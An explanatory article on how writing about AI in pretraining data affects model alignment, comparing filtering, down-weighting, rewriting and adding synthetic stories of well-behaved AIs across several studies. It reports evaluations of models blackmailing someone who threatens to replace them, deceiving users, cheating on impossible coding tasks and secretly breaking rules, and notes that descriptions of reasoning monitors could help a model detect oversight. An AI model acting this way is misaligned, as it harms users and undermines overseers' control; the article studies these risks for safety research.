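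Training on stories about good AIs also improved models' choices less than training on documents written for the test situations. The researchers rewrote public-domain novels to include virtuous AIs, for instance by giving Huckleberry Finn a cheerful and loyal AI companion. These stories supplied about 880 million tokens of midtraining data. But much of a novel's text is plot and scenery, and being a loyal companion to Huckleberry Finn has little in common with designing a successor model.

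### OpenAI's test with a larger model

Two months later, in OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026), a team led by Tomek Korbak tested part of this method on a more capable system, a pretrained model about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini reasoning model. They trained one copy on 230,000 of the synthetic documents about aligned AIs (about 340 million tokens) and another on the same number about misaligned AIs. A third copy skipped this stage.

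The team then trained all three models to reason, using worked examples and rewards for correct answers in mathematics, programming and similar tasks. They left out safety training because it could have hidden the effect of the documents.

On the two-option questions from the earlier experiment, the copy trained on aligned documents did best, the one without extra documents came second, and the one trained on misaligned documents did worst, as expected. The differences were smaller than in the earlier experiment, and all three copies made far fewer misaligned choices. The gap was smaller still on the textbook questions. According to the post's introduction, such effects tend to disappear after reasoning training, but the detailed results still show a clear difference.

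The team then ran seven chat tests, which checked, for example, whether the models deceived users in situations based on real ChatGPT conversations, followed OpenAI's rules for model behaviour, or blackmailed a person who threatened to replace them. On five tests, the copy trained on aligned documents and the copy trained on misaligned documents got similar scores. The aligned copy did better on the blackmail test, and the misaligned copy did better on a test of concern for people's long-term wellbeing.

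Both of these copies did at least as well as the one trained on no extra documents. The documents' subject may therefore have mattered more than whether the AIs in them behaved well. OpenAI suggests that training on descriptions of failures could make those failures more salient to a model, which might help it learn good behaviour more efficiently in later training.

The team also tested the models as agents, which carry out tasks in several steps. Some tests included chances to break rules secretly. Others used programming problems that were impossible to solve honestly, so a passing result meant the model had cheated. Averaged over all these tests, the three copies did not differ significantly.

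### Why the two experiments disagree

Across the experiments, accounts of aligned and misaligned AIs moved the models' choices in opposite directions on the questions closest to the training documents. The results differ on how much this matters elsewhere, but the experiments also differ in several ways.

| | Tice and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 6.9 billion parameters | About the size of o4-mini |
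| Filtering of ordinary AI discourse | In one main version | None |
| Synthetic documents | About 5.5 billion tokens throughout, or 500 million late | About 340 million tokens late |
| Later training | Conversations and preferences, including safety examples | Reasoning with rewards, without safety examples |
| Behaviour tests | Two-option and personality questions | Two-option questions, chats and agent tasks |

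The amount of synthetic text is unlikely to explain the whole difference. In the smaller model, 500 million synthetic tokens at the end of training were enough to produce misalignment rates of 1 or 74 percent, depending on their content, and rates of 9 or 43 percent after post-training. OpenAI used about two-thirds as many tokens. The effect could also have been weaker because OpenAI's model had probably learned from far more other text, or because it went through reasoning training that the smaller models did not have.

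Tice and colleagues could not test the smaller models in chats or agent tasks, where those models might also have shown no difference. OpenAI's results are therefore consistent with the earlier scores, but they are a reason not to treat a multiple-choice score as a measure of how a deployed assistant will act.

OpenAI's experiment also can't show whether ordinary web discourse about AI is harmless. All three copies came from the same model, pretrained on the same web pages. The team added text about AI but removed none, so its results don't show how the model would have behaved without those pages.

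In May 2026, Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Teaching Claude Why* that training older Claude models on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories of AIs behaving well improved the models' behaviour. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour on one test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Training directly on cases like those in the test also improved the test score, but separate audits showed no gain.

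This fits OpenAI's finding that an effect on cases close to the training examples may not carry over to less similar ones. It also shows that some training text can have broader effects, so OpenAI's negative result may apply to the scenarios it used rather than to every account of a good AI. Like OpenAI, the Anthropic team tested adding chosen material, not removing bad web pages.

### What the blocklist removed

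The filtering experiment is therefore the main evidence about ordinary web pages, but its blocklist selected pages by the terms they contained, not by how careless they were. The list had nearly 700 terms in nine categories. Some terms were enough on their own to remove a document, including "OpenAI", "LLM", "transformer" and the names of fictional machines such as HAL 9000. The filter also removed any document that mentioned an intelligent entity, such as a robot, and contained a listed negative term, such as "kills" or "dangerous".

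These rules would remove both careful safety papers and baseless predictions of extinction. They could also remove documents that have little to do with either, such as a manual for an electrical transformer. The negative terms include "goals", so the rules could even remove a report on a football match between robots.

Tice and colleagues deliberately made their list broad. They labelled 529 documents by hand and designed the list to catch all 230 that described misaligned AIs or similar conflicts, while flagging less than 10 percent of the training data. They consider it too imprecise for a commercial model.

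The published examples of removed text are varied. One is a news report about a public discussion of military AI at Carnegie Mellon University. Another is an essay on six kinds of AI that ethical developers should avoid. A third is a podcast transcript that includes an advert for a networking course and a guest's remarks about conflict between humans and another intelligent species. None of these is obviously low-quality speculation.

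The filter therefore removed both high-quality and low-quality text about AI, along with some unrelated text. The filtered model's lower misalignment rate could come from losing serious warnings, film villains, unfounded predictions or any mixture of these. The synthetic documents don't separate these possibilities either, because the two sets differ in how the AI behaves, not in how well the text supports its claims. These experiments therefore don't show what low-quality speculation does by itself.

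DCLM's own filters widen the gap. They had probably discarded most rambling transcripts and careless forum posts about AI before the blocklist ran, so the comparison mainly covers text polished enough to pass DCLM's quality classifier.

The 500 billion tokens of pretraining data also predated nearly all of the recent growth in machine-written pages, because the DCLM team built its collection from Common Crawl pages saved before 2023. Some of the midtraining data may be newer, since 24 billion of its 50 billion tokens came from ClimbMix, a collection described in 2025.

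It isn't clear whether newer pages would make the effect stronger or weaker. They contain more reports of deceptive models and more mass-produced predictions of disaster, but also many conversations in which chatbots politely help people with routine tasks. To isolate the effect of quality, researchers could filter a recent crawl in two ways, removing careless text about AI from one copy and an equal amount of careful text from the other. The AIs described in the two sets of removed text should behave similarly. Researchers would then need to compare the resulting models in chats and agent tasks as well as on two-option questions.

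## Deleting, down-weighting, rewriting or adding text about AI

Until researchers run such an experiment, developers have to decide on incomplete evidence how to treat text about AI. They have four main options, which they can combine. The table shows each one applied to the 2023 radiologist article.

| Treatment | What the model would train on | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Delete | Nothing from the article | Accurate pages disappear when the filter misjudges them |
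| Down-weight | The article, but less often | Some bad text stays in |
| Rewrite | A new version that gives the date and notes the lack of evidence | Computing power, and new errors |
| Add | The article, plus other text to offset it | The extra text may slant the model's view of AI |

### Deleting a topic in two stages

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-documented procedure for deleting a topic from pretraining data. Its two-stage filter was meant to produce a model that knew little about the kinds of biology that could help someone build a weapon.

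The first stage is a keyword search. A language model picked out terms from 15,231 papers on dangerous topics, and the researchers kept a term only if such papers accounted for at least 40 percent of its occurrences in their collection of biology papers. This left 6,178 terms, such as "phlebovirus". About 92 percent of pretraining documents contained too few of these terms to need further checks.

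In the second stage, a classifier trained on 198,184 labelled documents evaluates the remaining 8 percent. Nearly all the expert-labelled documents were scientific papers, so the researchers had a language model rewrite some as lecture transcripts, exams and articles to help the classifier recognise the topic in other formats.

The keywords caught 98 percent of the relevant documents in a test set, but only 44 percent of the documents they flagged were relevant. That share was probably much lower on ordinary web pages. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier confirmed only about one in nine of the pretraining documents that the keywords had flagged.

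Building and running both stages took 0.83 percent as much computation as training the model. About half of that went to generating examples for the classifier.

O'Brien and colleagues then trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on differently filtered data. Guessing would score 25 percent on both biology tests.

| Filter | Dangerous biology, multiple choice | Dangerous biology, without seeing the options together | General ability |
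|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Keywords only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Keywords, then classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

The classifier let the researchers keep many harmless pages without losing much of the filter's effect. The models still did poorly on the biology tests after 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. But they could use dangerous information when the researchers put it in the prompt, so web search could give a model the information that the filter had removed.

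### Why keywords can't find careless forecasts

This procedure works because papers on dangerous viruses use words that are rare elsewhere. Careless and careful forecasts about AI share a vocabulary. Compare two invented sentences:

- "AI will replace every radiologist by 2030."
- "I put the chance that AI will replace every radiologist by 2030 at 2 percent, because hospitals need someone to examine patients and answer for mistakes."

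The second sentence contains every word of the first, so any blocklist that flags the careless forecast also flags the careful one. A developer could exempt pages that contain "because" or "percent", but a content farm's script could easily add those words.

The 40 percent rule wouldn't solve this. Suppose "superintelligence" appears in 300 of 1,000 careless pages about AI and 400 of 1,000 careful ones. Then 43 percent of the pages containing the word are careless, so it would go on the list, and deleting every page that contains it would remove more careful pages than careless ones.

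The AI blocklist from Tice and colleagues had a similar problem. Technical terms such as "machine learning", "transformers" and "neural networks" were among the keywords that most often triggered it. The researchers suggest that a multi-stage filter or a trained classifier could be more precise.

A classifier could learn more than vocabulary, but it would need labelled examples of careless and careful writing about AI. The biology collection and its test questions cost over $200,000 to create, and their creators could at least rely on experts to identify dangerous papers. A classifier would learn little from labels as inconsistent as the copy-editors' ratings of slop.

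Deleting only parts of a page could do less damage than deleting the whole page. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), Rathi and Radford tried to remove medical knowledge from models. Filtering individual tokens reduced medical ability as much as filtering whole documents did, with less harm to other abilities. Token filtering also worked better in larger models. Their largest filtered models did about as well on medical text as unfiltered models trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power.

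A similar filter might remove one wild prediction from the end of a careful programming tutorial. A filter can recognise a medical term on its own, but it would have to process the whole page to judge the prediction, because whether a forecast is careless depends on what the rest of the page leaves out.

### Training on a page less often

A developer who doubts the filter's judgement can down-weight a suspect page instead of deleting it. For example, a program could keep each such page with a probability of one in four. If text about AI makes up a share a of the corpus and every page about AI gets the weight w, the new share is

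wa ÷ (wa + 1 − a)

If text about AI makes up 9.3 percent of the corpus, the share that the AI blocklist flagged, giving it a weight of 0.25 would reduce it to 2.5 percent. But the proportion of that text that is careless would stay the same. To reduce that proportion, the developer has to give careless pages a lower weight than careful ones, which again requires a classifier that can distinguish them.

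Suppose 30 of every 100 pages about AI are careless, and a classifier labels 80 percent of each kind correctly. The developer can delete the pages it labels careless or give them a weight of 0.25:

| Treatment of pages labelled careless | Careless pages left | Careful pages left |
|---|---|---|
| Delete | 6 | 56 |
| Weight of 0.25 | 12 | 59.5 |

Down-weighting keeps 3.5 careful pages that deletion would remove, but it also keeps 6 careless ones. This can still be worthwhile because a classifier tends to make mistakes on the same kinds of page. If it rejects all rambling transcripts, deletion removes every interview like the radiologist's, while down-weighting keeps about a quarter of them.

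Down-weighting does little against mass-produced text. Suppose each suspect page has a 25 percent chance of being kept. If content farms publish 1,000 rewordings of one forecast, about 250 would remain. A fact that appears only on one suspect page would have a 75 percent chance of disappearing.

The direct evidence on text about AI doesn't cover intermediate weights, because Tice and colleagues compared a corpus with all of its AI discourse to one with almost none. Their results don't show whether a quarter of the text would have a quarter of the effect. A developer could also keep a page at full weight and label its source or quality, as in metadata conditioning.

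### Rewriting a page to add context

Rewriting can keep the information on a page while changing how the page presents it. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) applied this to harmful web text. Two classifiers rated each page from 0 (safe) to 5, and each page received the higher of the two ratings. An eight-billion-parameter language model then rewrote pages in formats such as podcasts and classroom lessons, adding explanations of why the content was sensitive. One original page was little more than a caption for a postcard of a 1920 lynching in Minnesota. In the new version, a parent explains to a child what the picture shows and why it happened.

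The researchers turned the most harmful pages into conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request and explains why. They also turned those conversations into articles on ethics, which they called moral education. They trained models of 1.7 billion parameters on different combinations of this text, then gave each model ordinary safety training followed by some mathematics training. The table shows how often the models complied with harmful requests afterwards.

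| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest pages | 43.8% |
| Safest pages and rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, with moral education | 20.0% |

Deleting the harmful pages made the model slightly easier to misuse. Maini and colleagues think this happened because the model had not learned to recognise harmful requests. Rewriting alone helped a little, but most of the improvement came from the added refusals and moral education.

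A follow-up experiment suggests that deletion can also reduce a model's factual knowledge. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained similar models on 600 billion tokens each. A model trained with the rewritten and added text from the start answered 12.7 percent of trivia questions correctly, while a model trained only on safe pages answered 6.0 percent. Their average scores across seven tests were much closer, at 37.2 and 36.1 percent.

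The best time to introduce the new text depended on how the researchers generated answers. With ordinary sampling, the safest base models had trained only on safe pages for the first 20 or 60 percent of pretraining. With a search method that avoids text the model associates with harm, introducing the new text from the start of pretraining worked best.

Neither study tested speculation about AI, but the same approach could turn the radiologist article into an accurate report: "In March 2023, an ad-funded website predicted that no hospital would employ a radiologist by the end of 2025. It gave no evidence." This version is true even if the prediction was wrong. A program needs the date and source to write it, which text extraction often loses, and must detect that the article gives no evidence.

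### When rewriting polishes a false claim

Most large rewriting projects aim to make text more useful for training, not to correct it. According to Niklaus and colleagues, one project rewrote two trillion tokens of web text. Their own dataset, FinePhrase, contains 486 billion. One of their prompts asks for a list of frequently asked questions that "works as a standalone document". Applied to the radiologist article, it might produce this:

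"Will hospitals still need radiologists after 2025? No. AI systems will read all scans."

The answer no longer includes the date, the source or any sign that it was a guess. It also looks more like the text that many quality classifiers score highly.

Niklaus and colleagues found that the quality of the original pages made little difference to benchmark scores as long as they mixed the rewritten text with good web pages. This is useful for a developer who is short of text, but it also means that benchmarks may not reveal when many of the rewritten pages came from poor sources.

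The rewriting model can introduce errors. *RePro* (2025) compares several rewriting methods on a web page that lists five facts about Gallipoli. One method added loosely related material, such as the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand. *RePro* warns that such additions may raise a quality score while making the text less faithful to its source. Its own method, which rewards the rewriting model for staying faithful, removed the adverts and kept the five facts.

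A faithful rewrite helps only if the source is accurate. Such a rewrite of the radiologist article would improve the prose but repeat the false forecast. To correct the article, the program would have to depart from it, and a developer would then have to check whether each change corrected an error or added something invented.

Rewriting takes relatively little computation with a small model. Suppose a developer rewrites the 9.3 percent of Olmo 3's training mix that might concern AI, about 550 billion tokens, into versions of the same length. A one-billion-parameter model would use about 1 percent of the computation needed to train a seven-billion-parameter model on the whole mix, and an eight-billion-parameter model would use about 7 percent. The smaller model's rewrites would probably be good enough to raise benchmark scores, but the model is unlikely to distinguish sound claims about AI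 from unsound ones.

### Adding text about well-behaved AIs

A developer mainly concerned about a model's self-conception can leave the existing pages alone and add accounts of AIs that behave well. Tice and colleagues paid about $35,000 to train one of their models, but only about $500 per billion tokens of synthetic text. At that rate, adding 500 million tokens late in training would cost about $250.

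These additions lowered misalignment rates far more than deleting AI discourse did. When the researchers combined the two, filtering added a small benefit in most cases among base models, but this largely disappeared after post-training. They concluded that the gain did not justify the complexity of filtering or the risk of removing useful text. These findings apply only to their two-option questions.

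Added text can also backfire. In their biology project, O'Brien and colleagues also generated scientific text with deliberate errors, hoping to further reduce their filtered models' knowledge of dangerous topics. Training on this text often raised the models' scores on those topics instead. The researchers suspect that it made the models more familiar with biological language, which helped them guess the answers. A developer who adds thousands of stories about AIs resisting temptation should therefore check whether the stories teach the model something unintended.

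One objection to flattering stories about AI is that they replace one bias with another. For example, a company might use a model to review other AI agents' work, and the model might find a log entry that is 20 times as likely to come from a saboteur as from an honest agent. If the model assumes that 5 percent of agents are saboteurs, it should put the chance of sabotage at 51 percent. If it has learned from its training data that only 0.1 percent are saboteurs, it should put the chance at 2 percent, and might ignore the entry.

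The documents from Tice and colleagues partly avoid this problem. In many of them, an AI considers a harmful action, sees why it is tempting and decides against it. A model can learn what misbehaviour looks like from such a story. But the AI in these documents always makes the right choice, so they could still lead a model to trust other AIs too much. The researchers didn't test how well their models judged other AIs.

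### The case for keeping bad text

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), Li, Chen and colleagues argue that training on bad text can make a model easier to correct later. They trained models of about one billion parameters on C4, a filtered web corpus, and added posts from the offensive forum 4chan. They kept the amount of C4 text constant and varied the 4chan share from 0 to 25 percent.

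Their explanation concerns how a model represents ideas. A model encodes each feature of a text, such as toxicity, as a direction in a space of numbers. It has more features than dimensions, so some directions overlap. The researchers define the entanglement of feature i as the largest value of

|vᵢ · vⱼ|

over all other features j, where each v is a direction of length 1. A value of 0 means that the feature overlaps with no other, and 1 means that it shares a direction with another feature. In a very small model, a rare feature became less entangled as the researchers added examples of it. If the same happens with toxicity, developers can suppress it without disturbing much else.

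The next table gives toxicity scores from 0 to 100 on one test. Steering shifts the model's internal activity away from the toxic direction while it writes.

| Later treatment | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Training on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on preferences between answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

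The 4chan text made the untreated model more toxic but improved the result of every later treatment. Weak steering gives the fairest comparison between the two steered models because it barely affected how well either predicted ordinary text, while strong steering damaged the 4chan model's predictions more than the other model's. Above about 10 percent 4chan text, adding more made the steered model more toxic again, though still less toxic than the steered model without any.

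Careless speculation about AI may not have the same benefit. Toxic posts have distinctive wording, so a model can learn to recognise them and developers can train it not to write that way. But a fluent forecast without evidence looks much like one with evidence. The unsupported forecast also makes a factual claim, which the model may retain even if it learns to write more carefully.

To reconcile these results with their own, O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from a small number of documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity or compliance with harmful requests. If they are right, deletion is better suited to specific false claims, such as an invented ability of an obscure product, than to a model's idea of how AIs behave, which the model can pick up from novels, news and conversations across the corpus. This explanation doesn't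 fully account for the AI discourse experiment, in which the filtered base model had a lower misalignment rate, though much of that advantage disappeared after post-training.

### Should developers remove most writing about AI?

Some people want developers to remove a very large amount of writing about AI from pretraining data, including safety research and stories about hostile machines, and to add stories in which AIs help people. They argue that post-training trains a model to identify as an AI, so the model will draw on the text about AIs in its pretraining data. Safety research is an unusually concentrated source of text about AIs that deceive people and seek power. Advocates don't ask researchers to stop publishing it. They regard removal as one imperfect safeguard among several, and think even a small reduction in risk would make it worthwhile.

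The team that ran the filtering experiment doesn't expect to recommend such removal. One member worried that it would make models much worse at reasoning about AI, which could make them less useful for safety research and for advising policymakers and the public about risk. For example, a developer might ask a filtered model to look for deception in another system, a subject largely missing from the model's training data.

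Another objection concerns reward hacking, in which a model scores well on a task without doing what its developers wanted. A model that has never read about reward hacking may try it less often. But if it stumbles on a hack during training and is rewarded, it may understand less about why the behaviour is wrong and be less able to correct itself. A broad filter would remove much of what people have written about which AI actions are harmful and why.

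Other critics think the proposal misidentifies the main source of danger, because a capable system with its own goals could work out that power is useful without reading about it. Filtering might then remove the early, clumsy signs of misbehaviour that researchers can study now, without fixing the more serious problem.

These objections are mostly predictions too. The filtered model from Tice and colleagues scored 53 percent on MMLU, the same as the unfiltered one, but none of their general ability tests focused on AI risk or safety research. To test this directly, researchers could ask both models to find flaws in safety proposals or identify deception in records of other models' behaviour, then repeat the test with relevant papers in the prompt. The filtered biology models made good use of information supplied this way, so a model trained without safety research might still help someone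 who provides it. But understanding a subject well enough to do research on it may require more than a few papers.

Both sides could accept a narrower case for deletion. Tice and colleagues point out that detailed descriptions of how developers monitor a model's reasoning could help the model work out when someone is watching. They suggest selectively removing such material while also adding context to other accounts of misbehaviour and including more examples of good behaviour. This would keep most safety research in the corpus, along with all the careless forecasts unrelated to monitoring.

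### Sorting five documents

A developer who wanted to use all four treatments would need a rule for assigning them. In this invented example, programs give each document three scores from 0 to 1, for how likely it is to be about AI, how good it is and how likely it is to be machine-written. The developer also keeps a list of known sources. For documents that score at least 0.5 for being about AI, the rule is:

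1. If the source is known and the quality score is at least 0.5, train on the document twice.
2. If the source is known and the quality score is lower, rewrite the document and add its date and speaker.
3. If the source is unknown and the machine-writing score is at least 0.8, delete the document.
4. Keep any other document with a probability of 0.25.

| Document | About AI | Quality | Machine-written | Source | Treatment |
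|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University paper on a model that hides its goals | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.05 | Known | Train twice |
| Transcript of the radiologist's interview | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.03 | Known | Rewrite |
| Radiologist article of 2023 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.97 | Unknown | Delete |
| Korean engineer's bilingual chatbot review | 0.98 | 0.45 | 0.85 | Unknown | Delete |
| Forum post predicting extinction by Christmas | 0.97 | 0.10 | 0.02 | Unknown | Keep one in four |

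The rule handles the 2023 article correctly, although the article's quality score is more than twice the interview's. It clearly mishandles the engineer's review. The engineer wrote the review without a model, but the detector misclassified it because it mixes languages, and a personal blog isn't on the list of known sources.

Raising the deletion threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 would keep the review from being deleted, without extra computation. But suppose the change also spares 20,000 human-written pages and 80,000 machine-written ones for every million pages about AI from unknown sources. Rule 4 would keep a quarter of each, so the corpus would gain 5,000 human-written pages and 20,000 machine-written ones.

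The developer could instead keep the threshold at 0.8 and check every page marked for deletion with a better detector. Suppose 300,000 pages are marked, including 30,000 that people wrote. At the $376 per 1,000 documents that Pangram cost in the comparison described earlier, the check would cost $112,800. Even if the detector found all 30,000 human-written pages, rule 4 would keep only about 7,500 of them, at about $15 each. Checking only bilingual pages would be much cheaper, but would save only pages by authors who had the same problem as the engineer.

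The first rule is also open to dispute. A developer concerned about what its model knows would gladly repeat the paper on hidden goals in the training data, but one concerned about how its model sees itself might include the paper only once, or add a passage about how the researchers caught the model they studied.

### What developers disclose

Outsiders can't check whether commercial developers use anything like this rule. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that several leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, had publicly mentioned filtering harmful content from pretraining data. None gave precise details of what they removed, how much they removed, how they did it or how they tested the result. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 gives no more detail.

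Developers have published more about adding text, including OpenAI's and Anthropic's experiments with accounts of AI behaviour. But these experiments don't show what the companies put into the training data of their released models.

Maini and colleagues propose that anyone who releases a training dataset should publish a safety report card with it. Theirs shows how the safety ratings are distributed and how often phrases linked to different kinds of harm appear per million tokens. A similar card for AI discourse could give the share of text about AI before and after filtering, broken down by date and type of source, and the amount of synthetic text the developer added. Companies could publish these totals without releasing the documents.
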